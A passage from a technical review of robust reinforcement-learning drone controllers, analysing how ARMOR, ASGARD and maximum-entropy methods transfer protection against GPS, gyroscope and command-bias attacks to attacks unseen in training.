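A further test used stealthy GPS attacks, in which the bias grew at a constant rate or in small steps. ARMOR completed 80.7% of these missions and RARL 63.2%. ARMOR's success rate was only about 6 points lower than under the ordinary GPS attack, but its average drift rose from 0.1 to 3.2 metres.

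### From GPS to gyroscope and back

For the zero-shot tests, each policy trained on attacks against a single sensor. The two-sensor attacks in the table also excluded that sensor.

| Trained on | Attacked in the test | ARMOR success | ARMOR crashes | RARL success | RARL crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
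| Gyroscope | GPS | 70% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 8% | 5% | 80% |

Baseline-RL's success rate was 0% for both sensors, so the transferred fraction is the zero-shot score divided by the trained-for score. For ARMOR it is 60/83 = 0.72 from GPS to gyroscope and 70/87 = 0.80 from gyroscope to GPS. For RARL the fractions are 0 and 5/82 = 0.06.

RARL does better when the score is the share of missions without a crash. Baseline-RL scores 0% on this measure and both trained-for policies score 100%. RARL's fractions are 0.40 from GPS to gyroscope and 0.30 in the other direction, while ARMOR's are 1.00 and 0.95. Adversarial training on one sensor therefore helped the drone avoid crashing when another was attacked, but the drone still rarely reached its goal.

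Transfer from gyroscope to GPS attacks had the higher success fraction, but it was the weaker direction when judged by drift. Under GPS attack, ARMOR's average error was 0.6 metres after gyroscope training, six times the 0.1 metres for the policy trained on GPS attacks. Under gyroscope attack, its average error was 3.5 degrees after GPS training, compared with 2.3 degrees for the policy trained on gyroscope attacks.

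The trained-for scores may also come from the wrong policies, because the paper does not say whether ARMOR trained on all five sensors for the first table or separately on each. A policy trained only on gyroscope attacks might score higher than 83% against them. If it scored 95%, for example, the fraction from GPS to gyroscope would fall from 0.72 to 0.63.

The number of test missions is also missing. If the 60% came from 20 missions, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 81%, and the fraction could range from 0.46 to 0.98. With 100 missions, the fraction could range from 0.61 to 0.84. So the difference between 0.72 and 0.80 may be due to chance. The gap between ARMOR and RARL is much too large to be due to chance in the test missions, even with 20 missions each, although differences between training runs could still affect it.

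### What a second false sensor adds

Adding the accelerometer to the attack lowered ARMOR's success rate by 10 percentage points in one test and 15 in the other. Dash and colleagues attribute the drop to compounding effects and leave it for future work.

However, the scores could arise without any special interaction between the sensors. ARMOR completed 83% of missions when it had trained on accelerometer attacks and faced one alone. If an accelerometer attack independently caused 17% of otherwise successful missions to fail, the expected scores would be 0.60 × 0.83 = 50% and 0.70 × 0.83 = 58%, close to the observed 50% and 55%. This is only a rough check, because the policies in the two-sensor tests had not trained on accelerometer attacks and may have been more vulnerable to them.

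No policy was trained on either two-sensor attack, so the transferred fractions for these attacks are unknown. If policies trained on the attack they face did no better against two false sensors than against a false accelerometer alone, ARMOR's fractions would be at least 50/83 = 0.60 and 55/83 = 0.66.

A coordinated attack could be much harder to withstand. The scripts added a drift to the GPS readings and an oscillation to the accelerometer readings, so the false position and the false motion were inconsistent. An attacker who controlled both sensors could make them agree. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) excludes multi-sensor attacks on the grounds that it is hard to interfere with several sensors on a moving vehicle at once. But *Software solutions for mitigating physical attacks against robotic autonomous vehicles* (Dash, 2025) describes an earlier defence, DeLorean, that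 identifies the compromised sensors and uses historical data to recover, even when there are several. ARMOR has no separate step of this kind.

### Why training on drift might help against oscillation

The entries of the drone's state are physically related. Velocity is the rate at which position changes, and tilt makes the drone accelerate sideways. A false reading usually breaks one of these relations, and a history of states can reveal the break even when a single state does not.

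Suppose a GPS attack adds 20 metres to the reported position over 60 seconds, or 0.33 metres per second. The simulator's time step in the first version of the paper is 0.004 seconds, so if the student reads one state per step, 200 states cover 0.8 seconds. In that time, the reported position moves 27 centimetres further than it would at the reported velocity.

False orientation readings leave a different kind of evidence, because the drone's motion does not match its reported tilt. If the drone is tilted by 10 degrees while the reported tilt oscillates around zero, it accelerates sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared and gains 1.4 metres per second within the 0.8-second window, which a level drone would not do.

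A student could learn both comparisons, but training on GPS attacks rewards only the first. The four-legged robot that learned to resist pushes from the left still fell when pushed from the right, so a network can fail to generalize even between much more similar disturbances. The GPS-trained policy may have succeeded for the simpler reason that it averages over its history, which would smooth out a fast oscillation in any entry without detecting that the gyroscope reading is false.

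Averaging does not remove a drift, so it cannot explain the transfer from gyroscope to GPS. The transfer is also surprising because the last 200 states show how fast the GPS error is growing but not how large it has become. In the example above, the error is 5 metres after 15 seconds and 15 metres after 45 seconds, but the mismatch within that window is 27 centimetres both times. Yet ARMOR's average drift was only 0.6 metres after gyroscope training and 0.1 metres after GPS training. The student may retain information from before the window, or the states may be more than 0.004 seconds apart, though a somewhat longer window would have the same problem. Dash and colleagues do not explain how the student recovers the full error.

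The latent state may also help the policy transfer. The policy never reads the false values directly, and its response may still be reasonable if the encoder maps an unfamiliar history to a latent state similar to those in training. But the student loss doesn't ensure this for attacks absent from training. The latent state is also large enough, at 20 components, to hold nearly all of the teacher's input, which in the example consists of the 12-number state and about eight numbers of privileged information.

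Dash and colleagues suggest that the variance helps because it gives the policy a measure of the encoder's uncertainty, which the policy can use to adjust under unseen attacks. This would require the variance to rise when the attack is unfamiliar. They do not report whether it does, and a neural network can assign high confidence to wrong outputs on inputs unlike its training data. The prediction of attack type is an even less likely explanation, because a student trained only on GPS attacks has never had a gyroscope attack as a correct answer.

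### Which ablation would show the cause

Baseline-RL lacks ARMOR's encoder, and with it the history, the latent state and the privileged information. Because all of these are missing at once, its failure shows that ARMOR as a whole helps, but cannot show which part is responsible for the transfer. An ablation that removed one part at a time would measure what each contributes.

The most useful missing comparison is with a PPO policy that has an LSTM, reads the same 200 states, and trains on the same GPS attacks without a teacher. If it also completed about 60% of missions under gyroscope attack, the history of states would be enough to explain the result. If it completed almost none, much of the result would have to come from the teacher or the latent state.

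History is likely to matter because, once a fixed attacker falsifies the observations, the policy faces a partially observable problem, for which the best policy generally depends on past observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid to a target while avoiding traps. The attacker may report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. Under this attack, the policy that is best without an attacker repeatedly walks into a trap, while a policy that uses its history can be robust. The grid policy is an exact table, so its failure does not come from errors in a neural network. In simulated robots, adversarial training also produced more robust policies when they had an LSTM.

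A second ablation would vary only the length of ARMOR's history, for example 1, 20, 200 and 1,000 states. Transfer to an oscillating gyroscope should improve until the history is long enough to average out the oscillation. Transfer to a drifting GPS should keep improving with even longer histories if the student uses them to reconstruct the drone's position.

Training a teacher on the same attacks without xₜ could isolate the effect of the privileged information. In a related comparison for false commands, Salehi and Pattabiraman found that a controller without an encoder did about equally well with and without privileged information in training. This suggests that the information helps little by itself, but the comparison doesn't show how much it adds to an encoder that reads a history.

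The tests also changed the sensor and the attack pattern at once. The GPS bias always drifted and the gyroscope bias always oscillated, so either change could explain a poor score. Tests with an oscillating GPS bias and a drifting gyroscope bias would separate the two effects.

The time pattern of an attack can matter even when the sensor stays the same. At least one defence besides *SpecGuard*'s successor has this gap. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation and Spoofing* (2026) trained policies to keep small drones apart despite GPS errors drawn independently at each step. At a corruption rate of 0.95, the drones had about 5 near mid-air collisions per episode, compared with 18 under ordinary policies. However, the method does not cover an attacker who keeps the error in one direction over many steps, as in GPS drift.

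### How much RARL's failure proves

Dash and colleagues base their claim that adversarial training fails against unseen attacks mainly on RARL's scores of 0% and 5%. But in the original RARL work by Pinto and colleagues, the attacker applied forces to a robot's body, and the policy received true observations. In the drone study, the attacker falsifies the observations. This problem is harder and closer to the one ATLA addresses, which alternates between training the policy and training a sensor attacker.

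The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. ARMOR's student takes 200 past states as input, while the paper describes no such history for the RARL policy. If RARL lacked one, memory alone might account for much of the gap. An ATLA policy with an LSTM would have been a stronger baseline.

Dash and colleagues did not include SpecGuard in their comparison. SpecGuard reconstructs the drone's state from historical data to reduce the effect of false readings, then trains the policy adversarially on the effect that remains. In tests on simulated and real vehicles, it recovered from 92% of attacks, with a success rate above 90% on the real ones. A zero-shot test would show whether reconstruction and adversarial training work together on an unseen sensor.

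The results show that one version of RARL, trained on one spoofed sensor, failed on another, but not that adversarial training must fail in this way.

### Untested sensors, vehicles and attackers

The study reports two of the 20 possible transfers from one of the five sensors to another. The zero-shot tests don't include the magnetometer or optical flow, and they include the accelerometer only in combination with another sensor. Transfer between GPS and optical flow might be easier, since both concern the drone's movement through space, but the reported scores can't confirm this.

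All the tests used one quadcopter model in one simulator. On a real drone, a false reading first passes through an estimator, which can spread the error to other parts of the state. A false GPS signal might then affect the velocity estimate as well as the position, leaving less mismatch for a student to use. The delay before the estimator detects an error can also matter. Han and Kim, who trained an attacker to steer drones by injecting gyroscope bias, report that in two common autopilots the bias alters the control outputs immediately, but the estimator can't detect it until slow GPS updates arrive.

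ARMOR's tests used only scripted biases. An attacker trained against the finished student could search for false readings that can't be identified from the student's history, and ARMOR has no scores against such an attack.

### Has anyone reproduced the results?

Dash and colleagues presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation, and their laboratory's page for it links to the code. Salehi and Pattabiraman, from the same laboratory, reused the public implementation of the teacher encoder and the policy in their work on false commands, but they excluded sensor attacks and so did not repeat the GPS and gyroscope tests. No independent group appears to have published a reproduction of the zero-shot scores. Anyone repeating the tests with the existing code could also report the other 18 transfers and the number of missions, and add the LSTM policy without a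 teacher.

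## A drone controller trained on one corrupted command and tested on the others

Dash and colleagues attacked ARMOR only through its sensors. In September 2026, Salehi and Pattabiraman studied the opposite case with ASGARD, a controller that flies a simulated quadcopter with true sensor readings while an attacker alters its commands. They trained one copy against false pitch commands and another against false gain commands, then attacked each copy through the three commands it had not been trained on. These six tests measure transfer to a new channel at the action stage.

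### A bias added after the policy has acted

The attacker adds a bias bₜ to the policy's command aₜ, whose four entries are pitch, roll, thrust and gain. The result is the false command

a′ₜ = aₜ + bₜ

In four of the attacks, the bias affects a single entry. A fifth attack alters all four at once.

| Command attacked | Range of bias | Longest attack | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | −4 to 4 | 90 s | Slows or reverses forward flight |
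| Roll | −1 to 1 | 90 s | Turns a small sideways correction into a hard lean |
| Thrust | −5 to 5 | 120 s | Disturbs climbing and descending |
| Gain | −15 to 15 | 150 s | Makes the drone sluggish, then makes it lurch |
| All four | −1 to 1 each | 60 s | All of the above |

### The monitor

ASGARD uses the same teacher-student training as ARMOR, and its policy also reads only a latent state. Salehi and Pattabiraman added another network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. The attacker alters the command before it reaches the monitor, which has three inputs:

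- the latent state lₜ, a list of 15 numbers that the encoder computes from the drone's recent history
- the received command a′ₜ, which may be false
- the expected next state ŝₜ₊₁, a prediction of the drone's state one step later.

From these it calculates a corrected command,

ãₜ = M(lₜ, a′ₜ, ŝₜ₊₁)

and the motors carry out ãₜ. The monitor does this at every step, whether or not there is an attack, so the attacker cannot stay below an alarm threshold.

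The teacher's privileged information here describes the attack on the commands, and the student encoder reads the last 80 time steps. The monitor also has a teacher and a student version, and the student version learns by minimising

‖M_student(lₜ, a′ₜ, ŝₜ₊₁) − M_teacher(l̄ₜ, ā′ₜ, s̄ₜ₊₁)‖²

where the bars mark the teacher's versions of the same quantities. Training applies the same attack to the teacher's command and the student's, so that both monitors have the same disturbance to correct.

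The monitor has an advantage over the policy because it acts after the attacker has changed the command. The policy can resist a false command only by observing that the drone has moved wrongly and compensating, which fails if the bias is larger than any command the policy can give. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1 and the attacker adds 4. Even if the policy outputs −1, the resulting command is 3. The monitor can replace that 3 with a sensible value before the drone moves.

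### Scores with attacks on all commands

For the tests, Salehi and Pattabiraman extended the quadcopter simulator that Panerati, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Fly*. As in the ARMOR study, a mission succeeds if the drone gets within 5 metres of its goal. The comparison includes ARMOR and Baseline-RL, a PPO controller without ASGARD's encoder or monitor. The table gives the percentage of missions that succeeded and the percentage that ended in a crash.

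| Command attacked | Baseline-RL success | Baseline-RL crashes | ARMOR success | ARMOR crashes | ASGARD success | ASGARD crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18% | 69% | 25% | 57% | 95% | 0% |
| Roll | 19% | 80% | 23% | 75% | 94% | 0% |
| Thrust | 61% | 3% | 68% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Gain | 64% | 35% | 85% | 14% | 94% | 0% |
| All four | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% | 10% |

ASGARD completed 67% of missions under the combined attack, even though that attack uses much smaller biases for pitch, thrust and gain than the single attacks do. If the four single attacks caused failures independently, it should have completed 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.94 = 81% under all four. As with the walking robot, success against attacks on single channels poorly predicted success against an attack on several.

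Salehi and Pattabiraman also tried roll attacks in which the bias grew steadily or in small steps. ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR crashed on every one, although ARMOR had completed 23% of missions under the ordinary roll attack. Salehi and Pattabiraman conclude that ARMOR fails because it cannot correct a command, not because the attacks are sudden, and the result fits that conclusion.

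Without any attack, ASGARD and Baseline-RL both reached a reward of about 4,000, ASGARD in roughly 300,000 simulation steps and Baseline-RL in 700,000. So the monitor does not appear to reduce reward in normal flight. Success rates without an attack would be more useful for comparison, but the study doesn't report them.

It does report drift, defined as the drone's average distance from its waypoint during the attack, but the measure is hard to interpret. Under the combined attack, Baseline-RL crashed on every mission with an average drift of 0.36 metres. Under the roll attack, ASGARD completed 94% of its missions with a drift of 0.39 metres. An early crash may keep the average low by ending the measurement. The small distances are also hard to reconcile with the success threshold of 5 metres, because a drone that averages less than half a metre from its waypoint should nearly always count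 as having arrived.

### From one command to the other three

For the zero-shot tests, Salehi and Pattabiraman randomly picked pitch and gain as the training attacks. The transferred fractions below use Baseline-RL's scores as the baseline and ASGARD's scores from the previous table as the trained-for scores.

| Trained on | Attacked in the test | Baseline | Zero-shot | Trained-for | Transferred fraction | Zero-shot crashes |
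|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 19% | 80% | 94% | 0.81 | 12% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 61% | 60% | 97% | −0.03 | 6% |
| Pitch | Gain | 64% | 91% | 94% | 0.90 | 5% |
| Gain | Pitch | 18% | 44% | 95% | 0.34 | 10% |
| Gain | Roll | 19% | 81% | 94% | 0.83 | 18% |
| Gain | Thrust | 61% | 96% | 97% | 0.97 | 0% |

Four of the six fractions are above 0.8. Transfer from pitch to roll is the least surprising of these, since the two commands are similar. Transfer from gain to thrust is more impressive and almost complete.

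The clear failure to generalise was from pitch to thrust. Under thrust attacks, the pitch-trained copy of ASGARD had a success rate of 60%, compared with 61% for Baseline-RL, which lacks ASGARD's encoder and monitor. Salehi and Pattabiraman conclude that training on one command is enough for ASGARD to generalise to unseen ones, which is too strong for this case. The pitch-trained copy did drift less, by 0.36 metres, compared with 0.61 for Baseline-RL and 0.39 for ASGARD when tested on the attack it was trained for. If drift means what its definition suggests, the pitch-trained copy flew more accurately than Baseline-RL but did not finish more of its missions.

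Something similar happened when the gain-trained copy was tested under a pitch attack. It crashed on 10% of missions, compared with 69% for Baseline-RL and none in the trained-for test. If every mission without a crash counts as a success, the fraction is (90 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 0.86 instead of 0.34. So gain training prevented most of the crashes. But 46% of missions ended with neither a crash nor a success, perhaps because a pitch attack slows forward flight and the drone ran out of time.

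### How firm the fractions are

The fractions depend on what Baseline-RL trained on, which the paper leaves unclear. The training curves show Baseline-RL learning without attacks, but one of its two versions received privileged information about the attacks during training, which would be pointless if there were none. The paper reports both versions under one name.

If Baseline-RL did train under attack, an undefended controller would probably score lower. If an undefended controller completed only 40% of missions under thrust attacks, the fraction from pitch to thrust would be (60 − 40) / (97 − 40) = 0.35, and pitch training would have helped after all. The other fractions would rise too, though less, because most are already close to 1.

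As in the ARMOR study, it is unclear whether the trained-for scores come from one copy trained on all the attacks or from a separate copy for each, but this matters less. Even if every specialist scored 100%, the maximum, the fractions would change only slightly. From pitch to roll, for example, the fraction would fall from 0.81 to 0.75.

The number of test missions is also missing. With 100 missions, a success rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 69%, so the fraction from pitch to thrust could lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.2, even if the other two scores were exact. That whole range is far below the 0.97 from gain to thrust, but because it includes zero, it would not show whether pitch training hurt or helped slightly.

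### ARMOR under command attacks

Salehi and Pattabiraman put ARMOR through the same six tests.

| Trained on | Attacked in the test | ARMOR success | ARMOR crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Roll | 18% | 81% |
| Pitch | Thrust | 50% | 10% |
| Pitch | Gain | 80% | 15% |
| Gain | Pitch | 16% | 82% |
| Gain | Roll | 14% | 86% |
| Gain | Thrust | 64% | 4% |

Salehi and Pattabiraman retrained ARMOR on command attacks and gave its teacher privileged information about them, as they did for ASGARD, so these scores do not show how well a defence against false sensor readings works against false commands. Testing this would require taking a copy trained on GPS attacks, for example, and altering its commands without retraining it. That experiment would be easy to run with the existing code and would fill a gap that the Robust Gymnasium benchmark also left.

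ARMOR scored below Baseline-RL in four of the six tests. Its transferred fractions for pitch, roll and thrust mean little, because ARMOR beat Baseline-RL by only 4 to 7 points in the trained-for tests on those commands. The gap is large enough to use only for the gain attack, where the transferred fraction from pitch training is (80 − 64) / (85 − 64) = 0.76.

According to the paper's summary, ASGARD's success rate in the zero-shot tests was roughly two to three times ARMOR's. The ratios calculated from the reported averages are lower, at 1.6 after pitch training (77% against 49%) and 2.4 after gain training (74% against 31%). The claim of five to six times fewer crashes is closer to the data, which give 4.6 and 6.1. The success ratio also varied widely between tests, from nearly 6 when gain-trained copies faced a roll attack to only 1.1 when pitch-trained copies faced a gain attack.

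ARMOR is most useful here as a rough stand-in for ASGARD without its monitor. In five of the six tests, ASGARD scored higher on an attack it had not seen in training than ARMOR did after training on that attack. On roll, ASGARD completed 80% of missions after training only on pitch, whereas ARMOR completed 23% after training on roll. So a monitor trained on a different command usually protected the drone better than an encoder and policy trained on the command under attack.

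The monitor may not be the only reason for ASGARD's results. Salehi and Pattabiraman say in one place that the student encoder takes past physical states as input, and in another that it also takes past commands. ARMOR's student takes only states. An encoder with both inputs can compare what the policy commanded with what the drone then did, which is the most direct evidence of a false command. Removing only the monitor from ASGARD would show how much it contributes.

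### What the monitor may have learned

The study doesn't explain why the protection carries over from one command to another. One possibility, which is an inference from the design and not a result, is that the monitor does not need to recognise the attack. The policy's command depends only on the latent state, aₜ = π(lₜ), and the monitor reads the same latent state. It could therefore learn to recompute the intended command and ignore the received one:

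M(lₜ, a′ₜ, ŝₜ₊₁) ≈ π(lₜ)

This monitor would correct false roll and pitch commands, whether the bias is large or small, because the calculation would not use the false value.

However, training on a single corrupted command does not require the monitor to recompute all four. During pitch training, the roll, thrust and gain commands always arrive intact, so a monitor can avoid mistakes by recomputing pitch and copying the other three, which is easier than recomputing them. Such a monitor would give no protection against attacks on roll, thrust or gain.

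The six scores look like a mixture of recomputing and copying. Recomputing would explain the near-complete transfer from gain to thrust, and copying would explain why pitch training did not raise the success rate under thrust attacks. If this is right, the outcome for each command could depend on chance factors in training, such as the random seed, and repeating the experiment might give good transfer to thrust and poor transfer to roll.

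This is easy to check on a finished monitor without flying a mission. An experimenter would hold the latent state and the expected next state fixed, change one entry of the received command, and record how far the corresponding output moves. The monitor is recomputing that command if the output does not change, and copying it if the output moves by the same amount. The test would show which attacks the monitor can correct, but not how well the drone would fly afterwards.

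### A protected copy of the policy

If the best monitor is one that recomputes π(lₜ), a designer could skip the training and replace the monitor with an exact second copy of the policy. The motors would then receive π(lₜ) whether the attacker altered one entry of the original command or all four, so the drone would complete as many missions as it does without an attack.

Salehi and Pattabiraman did not include this comparison, which matters most for judging ASGARD. The copy would have to run where the attacker couldn't alter its output, and it would need the true latent state, but ASGARD's monitor already needs both. ASGARD's 67% under the combined attack would probably look poor next to the copy's result.

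A learned monitor could still have advantages over a copy of the policy. It might fit on hardware too small for the policy, although control policies are usually small networks themselves. The received command might also contain information unavailable to the copy, such as a human pilot's override. The copy would discard the override, and so would a monitor that had learned to ignore the received command, unless its training included overrides.

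The idea of a protected duplicate dates back to at least 2018, when Fei, Tu and colleagues added a separate circuit board, BlueBox, to a commercial quadcopter in *Cross-Layer Retrofitting of UAVs Against Cyber-Physical Attacks*. The board sits between the autopilot and the motors, reads the sensors directly, and runs its own version of the drone's conventional control algorithm. The autopilot sends it data but can't access its software. The board takes over if the autopilot's motor commands clearly differ from its own. The hardware change involved only eight wires.

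Fei and colleagues tested the board in outdoor flights with malicious code in the autopilot. In one test, the code doubled the controller's gains, which made a drone without the board oscillate during an attack of about ten seconds. When the board was fitted, the duplicate controller took over. Detection sometimes lapsed when the drone was nearly steady, because the two controllers' commands then differed very little. The board also took over when the attackers stopped the control program or slowed its timer. The defence needed no training on attacks, so the distinction between trained and unseen channels doesn't apply to it. The paper presents flight recordings but no success rates over many missions, so its results can't be compared with ASGARD's.

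Pattabiraman's laboratory had already used a second controller. *PID-Piper* (Dash, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to predict the output of a vehicle's conventional controller and ran the two side by side. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the network took over until the attack ended. Across six vehicles, three of them real, this completed 83% of missions under attack, compared with 13% for an earlier recovery method. The study assumed that the attacker could not rewrite the firmware. The attacks falsified sensor readings, so the network had to resist false inputs as well as imitate the controller. When the sensors are accurate and only the command is false, an exact copy of the controller is enough, and it needs no threshold if it always drives the motors.

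### Other commands, other attackers

The study tests six of the 12 possible transfers between the four commands. It trained no copy of the controller on roll alone or thrust alone, so it's unknown whether, for example, training on thrust would protect against pitch attacks. The tested transfers can't be used to infer the untested ones, because the two directions between a pair of commands can differ widely. Transfer was 0.90 from pitch to gain and 0.34 from gain to pitch.

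The bias ranges make the commands even harder to compare. The gain bias can be 15 times as large as the roll bias, and the paper gives no units or common scale. Baseline-RL's scores give a rough measure of how harmful each attack was. It scored about the same under pitch and roll attacks (18% and 19%) and much higher under thrust and gain attacks (61% and 64%), so the thrust and gain attacks were milder. The high fractions for transfer to thrust and gain might have been lower if Salehi and Pattabiraman had raised those biases until Baseline-RL failed as often as it did under pitch attacks.

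ASGARD also relies on true sensor readings. If an attacker falsified the GPS readings, the encoder could compute a wrong latent state and the policy could issue a wrong command. A monitor or a protected copy of the policy would reproduce the error if it computed the command from the same latent state. ARMOR's encoder learned to handle false readings, so training one encoder on both kinds of attack is an obvious next step, although the two attacks require different responses to the same observations.

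The design also assumes that nobody alters the monitor's output before it reaches the motors. Fei and colleagues tested an attack at this stage by putting malicious code in the device that sets one motor's speed. Their board could not overrule the malicious code, but it estimated the motor's real thrust from the drone's movement and detected the attack within about 0.75 seconds. It then shifted the work to the other three motors. The drone lost control of its heading but kept control of roll and pitch, and could still land. ASGARD's policy might also notice such an attack through the drone's movement, but Salehi and Pattabiraman did not test this.

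All of ASGARD's scores come from one simulated quadcopter. The simulator by Panerati and colleagues can include realistic collisions and aerodynamic effects, but ASGARD has not been tested with a real drone's state estimator. In Doyle's example from linear control, an actuator error also corrupted the state estimate. If the same happened on a drone, each error that the monitor failed to correct would also distort the state history that the encoder uses to compute the next latent state.

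## Controllers trained without any attacker

ARMOR and ASGARD both trained under attack, which requires the designer to specify the perturbations in advance. A defence trained without an attacker might work against more attack channels, since its training would not tie it to a particular one.

### Rewarding a policy for varied actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the policy a bonus for acting unpredictably. It maximises

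J(π) = E[sum over t of r(sₜ, aₜ) + αH(π(· | sₜ))]

H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The coefficient α weights the bonus. Soft actor-critic, which several earlier experiments used, is an algorithm of this kind.

Researchers had long suspected that this bonus makes policies robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, gave the first proof. It starts with changed rewards. Maximising J is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward when an attacker may replace r with any r̃ from a certain set. For a single decision with α = 1, the set contains every r̃ for which

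log[sum over a of exp(r(a) − r̃(a))] ≤ ε

The exponential means that a deep cut to one reward uses up the attacker's budget quickly.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with two actions that earn 2 and 1. If ε = log 2, the set just includes the original rewards, and the formula gives these values:

| Chance of choosing the better action | Expected reward, no change | Expected reward, worst change |
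|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The maximum-entropy policy chooses the better action 73% of the time. The attacker's best response is to make the reward for both actions 1.62. If a policy always chooses the better action, the attacker can use its whole budget on that action and cut the reward to 1.31.

### What the guarantee covers

The second theorem concerns changes to the dynamics. An attacker replaces the transition law p with p̃, and the policy's score in an episode of T steps satisfies

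min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ T × exp(J(π; p, r̄)), with r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a)

The permitted laws are those for which the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of

log ∬ p(s′ | s, a) / p̃(s′ | s, a) da ds′

is at most ε. The integral is large when p̃ makes a movement unlikely that was likely in training. Because the limit applies to the whole episode, the attacker can change a few movements a lot or many movements slightly. For discrete actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a guarantee against a larger set of changes.

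However, the guarantee holds only if training uses the pessimistic reward r̄ instead of r, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that the policy is not guaranteed to be robust for the reward it trained on. The guarantee also covers only some changes to the dynamics. In their example, the next state is normally distributed, and the attacker may shift its mean only while also making the movement noisier, because a shift alone would make the integral infinite. Finally, the theorem requires the next state to have finite entropy, which rules out a continuous simulator that always produces the same movement from the same state and command. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover a typical simulated robot with a heavier torso.

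The guarantee also doesn't cover false observations. In both theorems the policy reads the true state, and only the reward or the physics changes. Entropy does not limit how much a false reading can change the policy's choice of action. If the policy draws its command from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the entropy is

½ log(2πeσ²)

This is the same whether the mean command changes gently or sharply between states. A larger σ does make the distributions for neighbouring states overlap more, which lowers the distance in Zhang's bound on the harm from sensor attacks. But designers often run a robot on the mean command alone, which removes this benefit.

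### Tests of maximum-entropy policies

Most of the 2021 experiments changed the dynamics. In one, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, and Eysenbach and Levine added an obstacle that was absent in training. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got past it. In another, they moved the puck partway through the episode, and only the policy with the largest α coped with large displacements.

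In a worst-case test, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the hole position most harmful to each policy. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

Adding noise to an ordinary policy does not have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, noise helped the ordinary policy get around a new obstacle but also sent it into penalized areas. The maximum-entropy policy acted with little randomness near those areas and more elsewhere.

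One experiment may have tested false observations. The main text describes moving a button closer to a robot arm or further away, but according to the appendix, the experimenters altered the observations so that the button appeared to have moved. If the appendix is right, the maximum-entropy policy tolerated a false reading better than the ordinary policy did, perhaps because its varied movements covered a wider area around the reported position. The test used a constant offset and only ten episodes, so it is weak evidence about sensor attacks.

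Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy training with both of Tessler's adversarial training methods by changing the robots' masses. With a large α, maximum-entropy training did at least as well. The comparison was not quite even, because Tessler's methods used DDPG, an older algorithm than soft actor-critic. Eysenbach and Levine tried to correct for this by giving Tessler's methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration. None of these changes helped much, except that the probabilistic version with a larger network did best on Hopper at high masses.

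A fairer test adds an attacker to soft actor-critic itself, as Liu and colleagues did with A2P. A2P beat plain soft actor-critic under changed mass and friction, so an attacker can add protection that the entropy bonus doesn't provide, although a larger entropy weight α might have narrowed the gap. Eysenbach and Levine trained no policy on varied masses, so their results lack the trained-for score needed to calculate a transferred fraction.

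### Newer tests at other stages

In 2025, researchers tested the same idea on commands and observations. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports training policies without noise on a pendulum and on Hopper, then adding uniform random noise to their commands. Policies trained with a larger entropy bonus failed less often over 100 episodes but earned less reward. The explanation is that a policy that acts partly at random in training is in danger wherever many actions lead to failure, so it learns to avoid such states even if they offer a high reward. The tests used only each policy's most probable command, so the robustness came from which states the policy visited, not from randomness in how it chose commands.

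Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested false observations on two chaotic systems. They trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy settings and measured

(cost with noisy observations − cost without noise) / cost without noise

Maximum-entropy policies generally lost less, but on one system the benefit grew only up to an intermediate entropy level and then reversed. Measures of the network's complexity reportedly help to describe this relationship. One is the product of the layers' norms, the upper bound on steepness from the linear-control section. If the entropy bonus happens to produce a less steep policy, it could help against false observations, but this isn't guaranteed.

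Both studies used only random noise, and neither compared its policies with adversarially trained ones. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea by rewarding a policy for visiting varied states as well as for taking varied actions. It proves that training with this bonus also solves a robust optimization problem in which the rewards can change. The method is meant to handle changes confined to one part of the environment.

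### A detector and a backup policy

Another approach leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a shield around it. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a shield from a detector that flags dangerous states and a backup policy that takes over when one is flagged. The shield is trained with an attacker even though the original policy is not, so this design only partly avoids having to specify the attack in advance.

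The attack shifts the machine's true state slightly, for example by moving a joint, and then lets the policy continue. The sensors still report the state correctly, so the attack belongs to the dynamics stage. Bayesian optimisation, a search algorithm, looks for displacements that make the policy fail.

Xiong and colleagues trained the detector, a classifier, on the runs from this search, labelling every state in a successful run as safe and every state after a harmful displacement as unsafe. They then trained the backup policy with PPO or DDPG. At each step the policy earned a reward of 1 if the detector classified the state as safe and 0 if not, plus a bonus for its safety margin, such as the robot's height above the level that counts as a fall.

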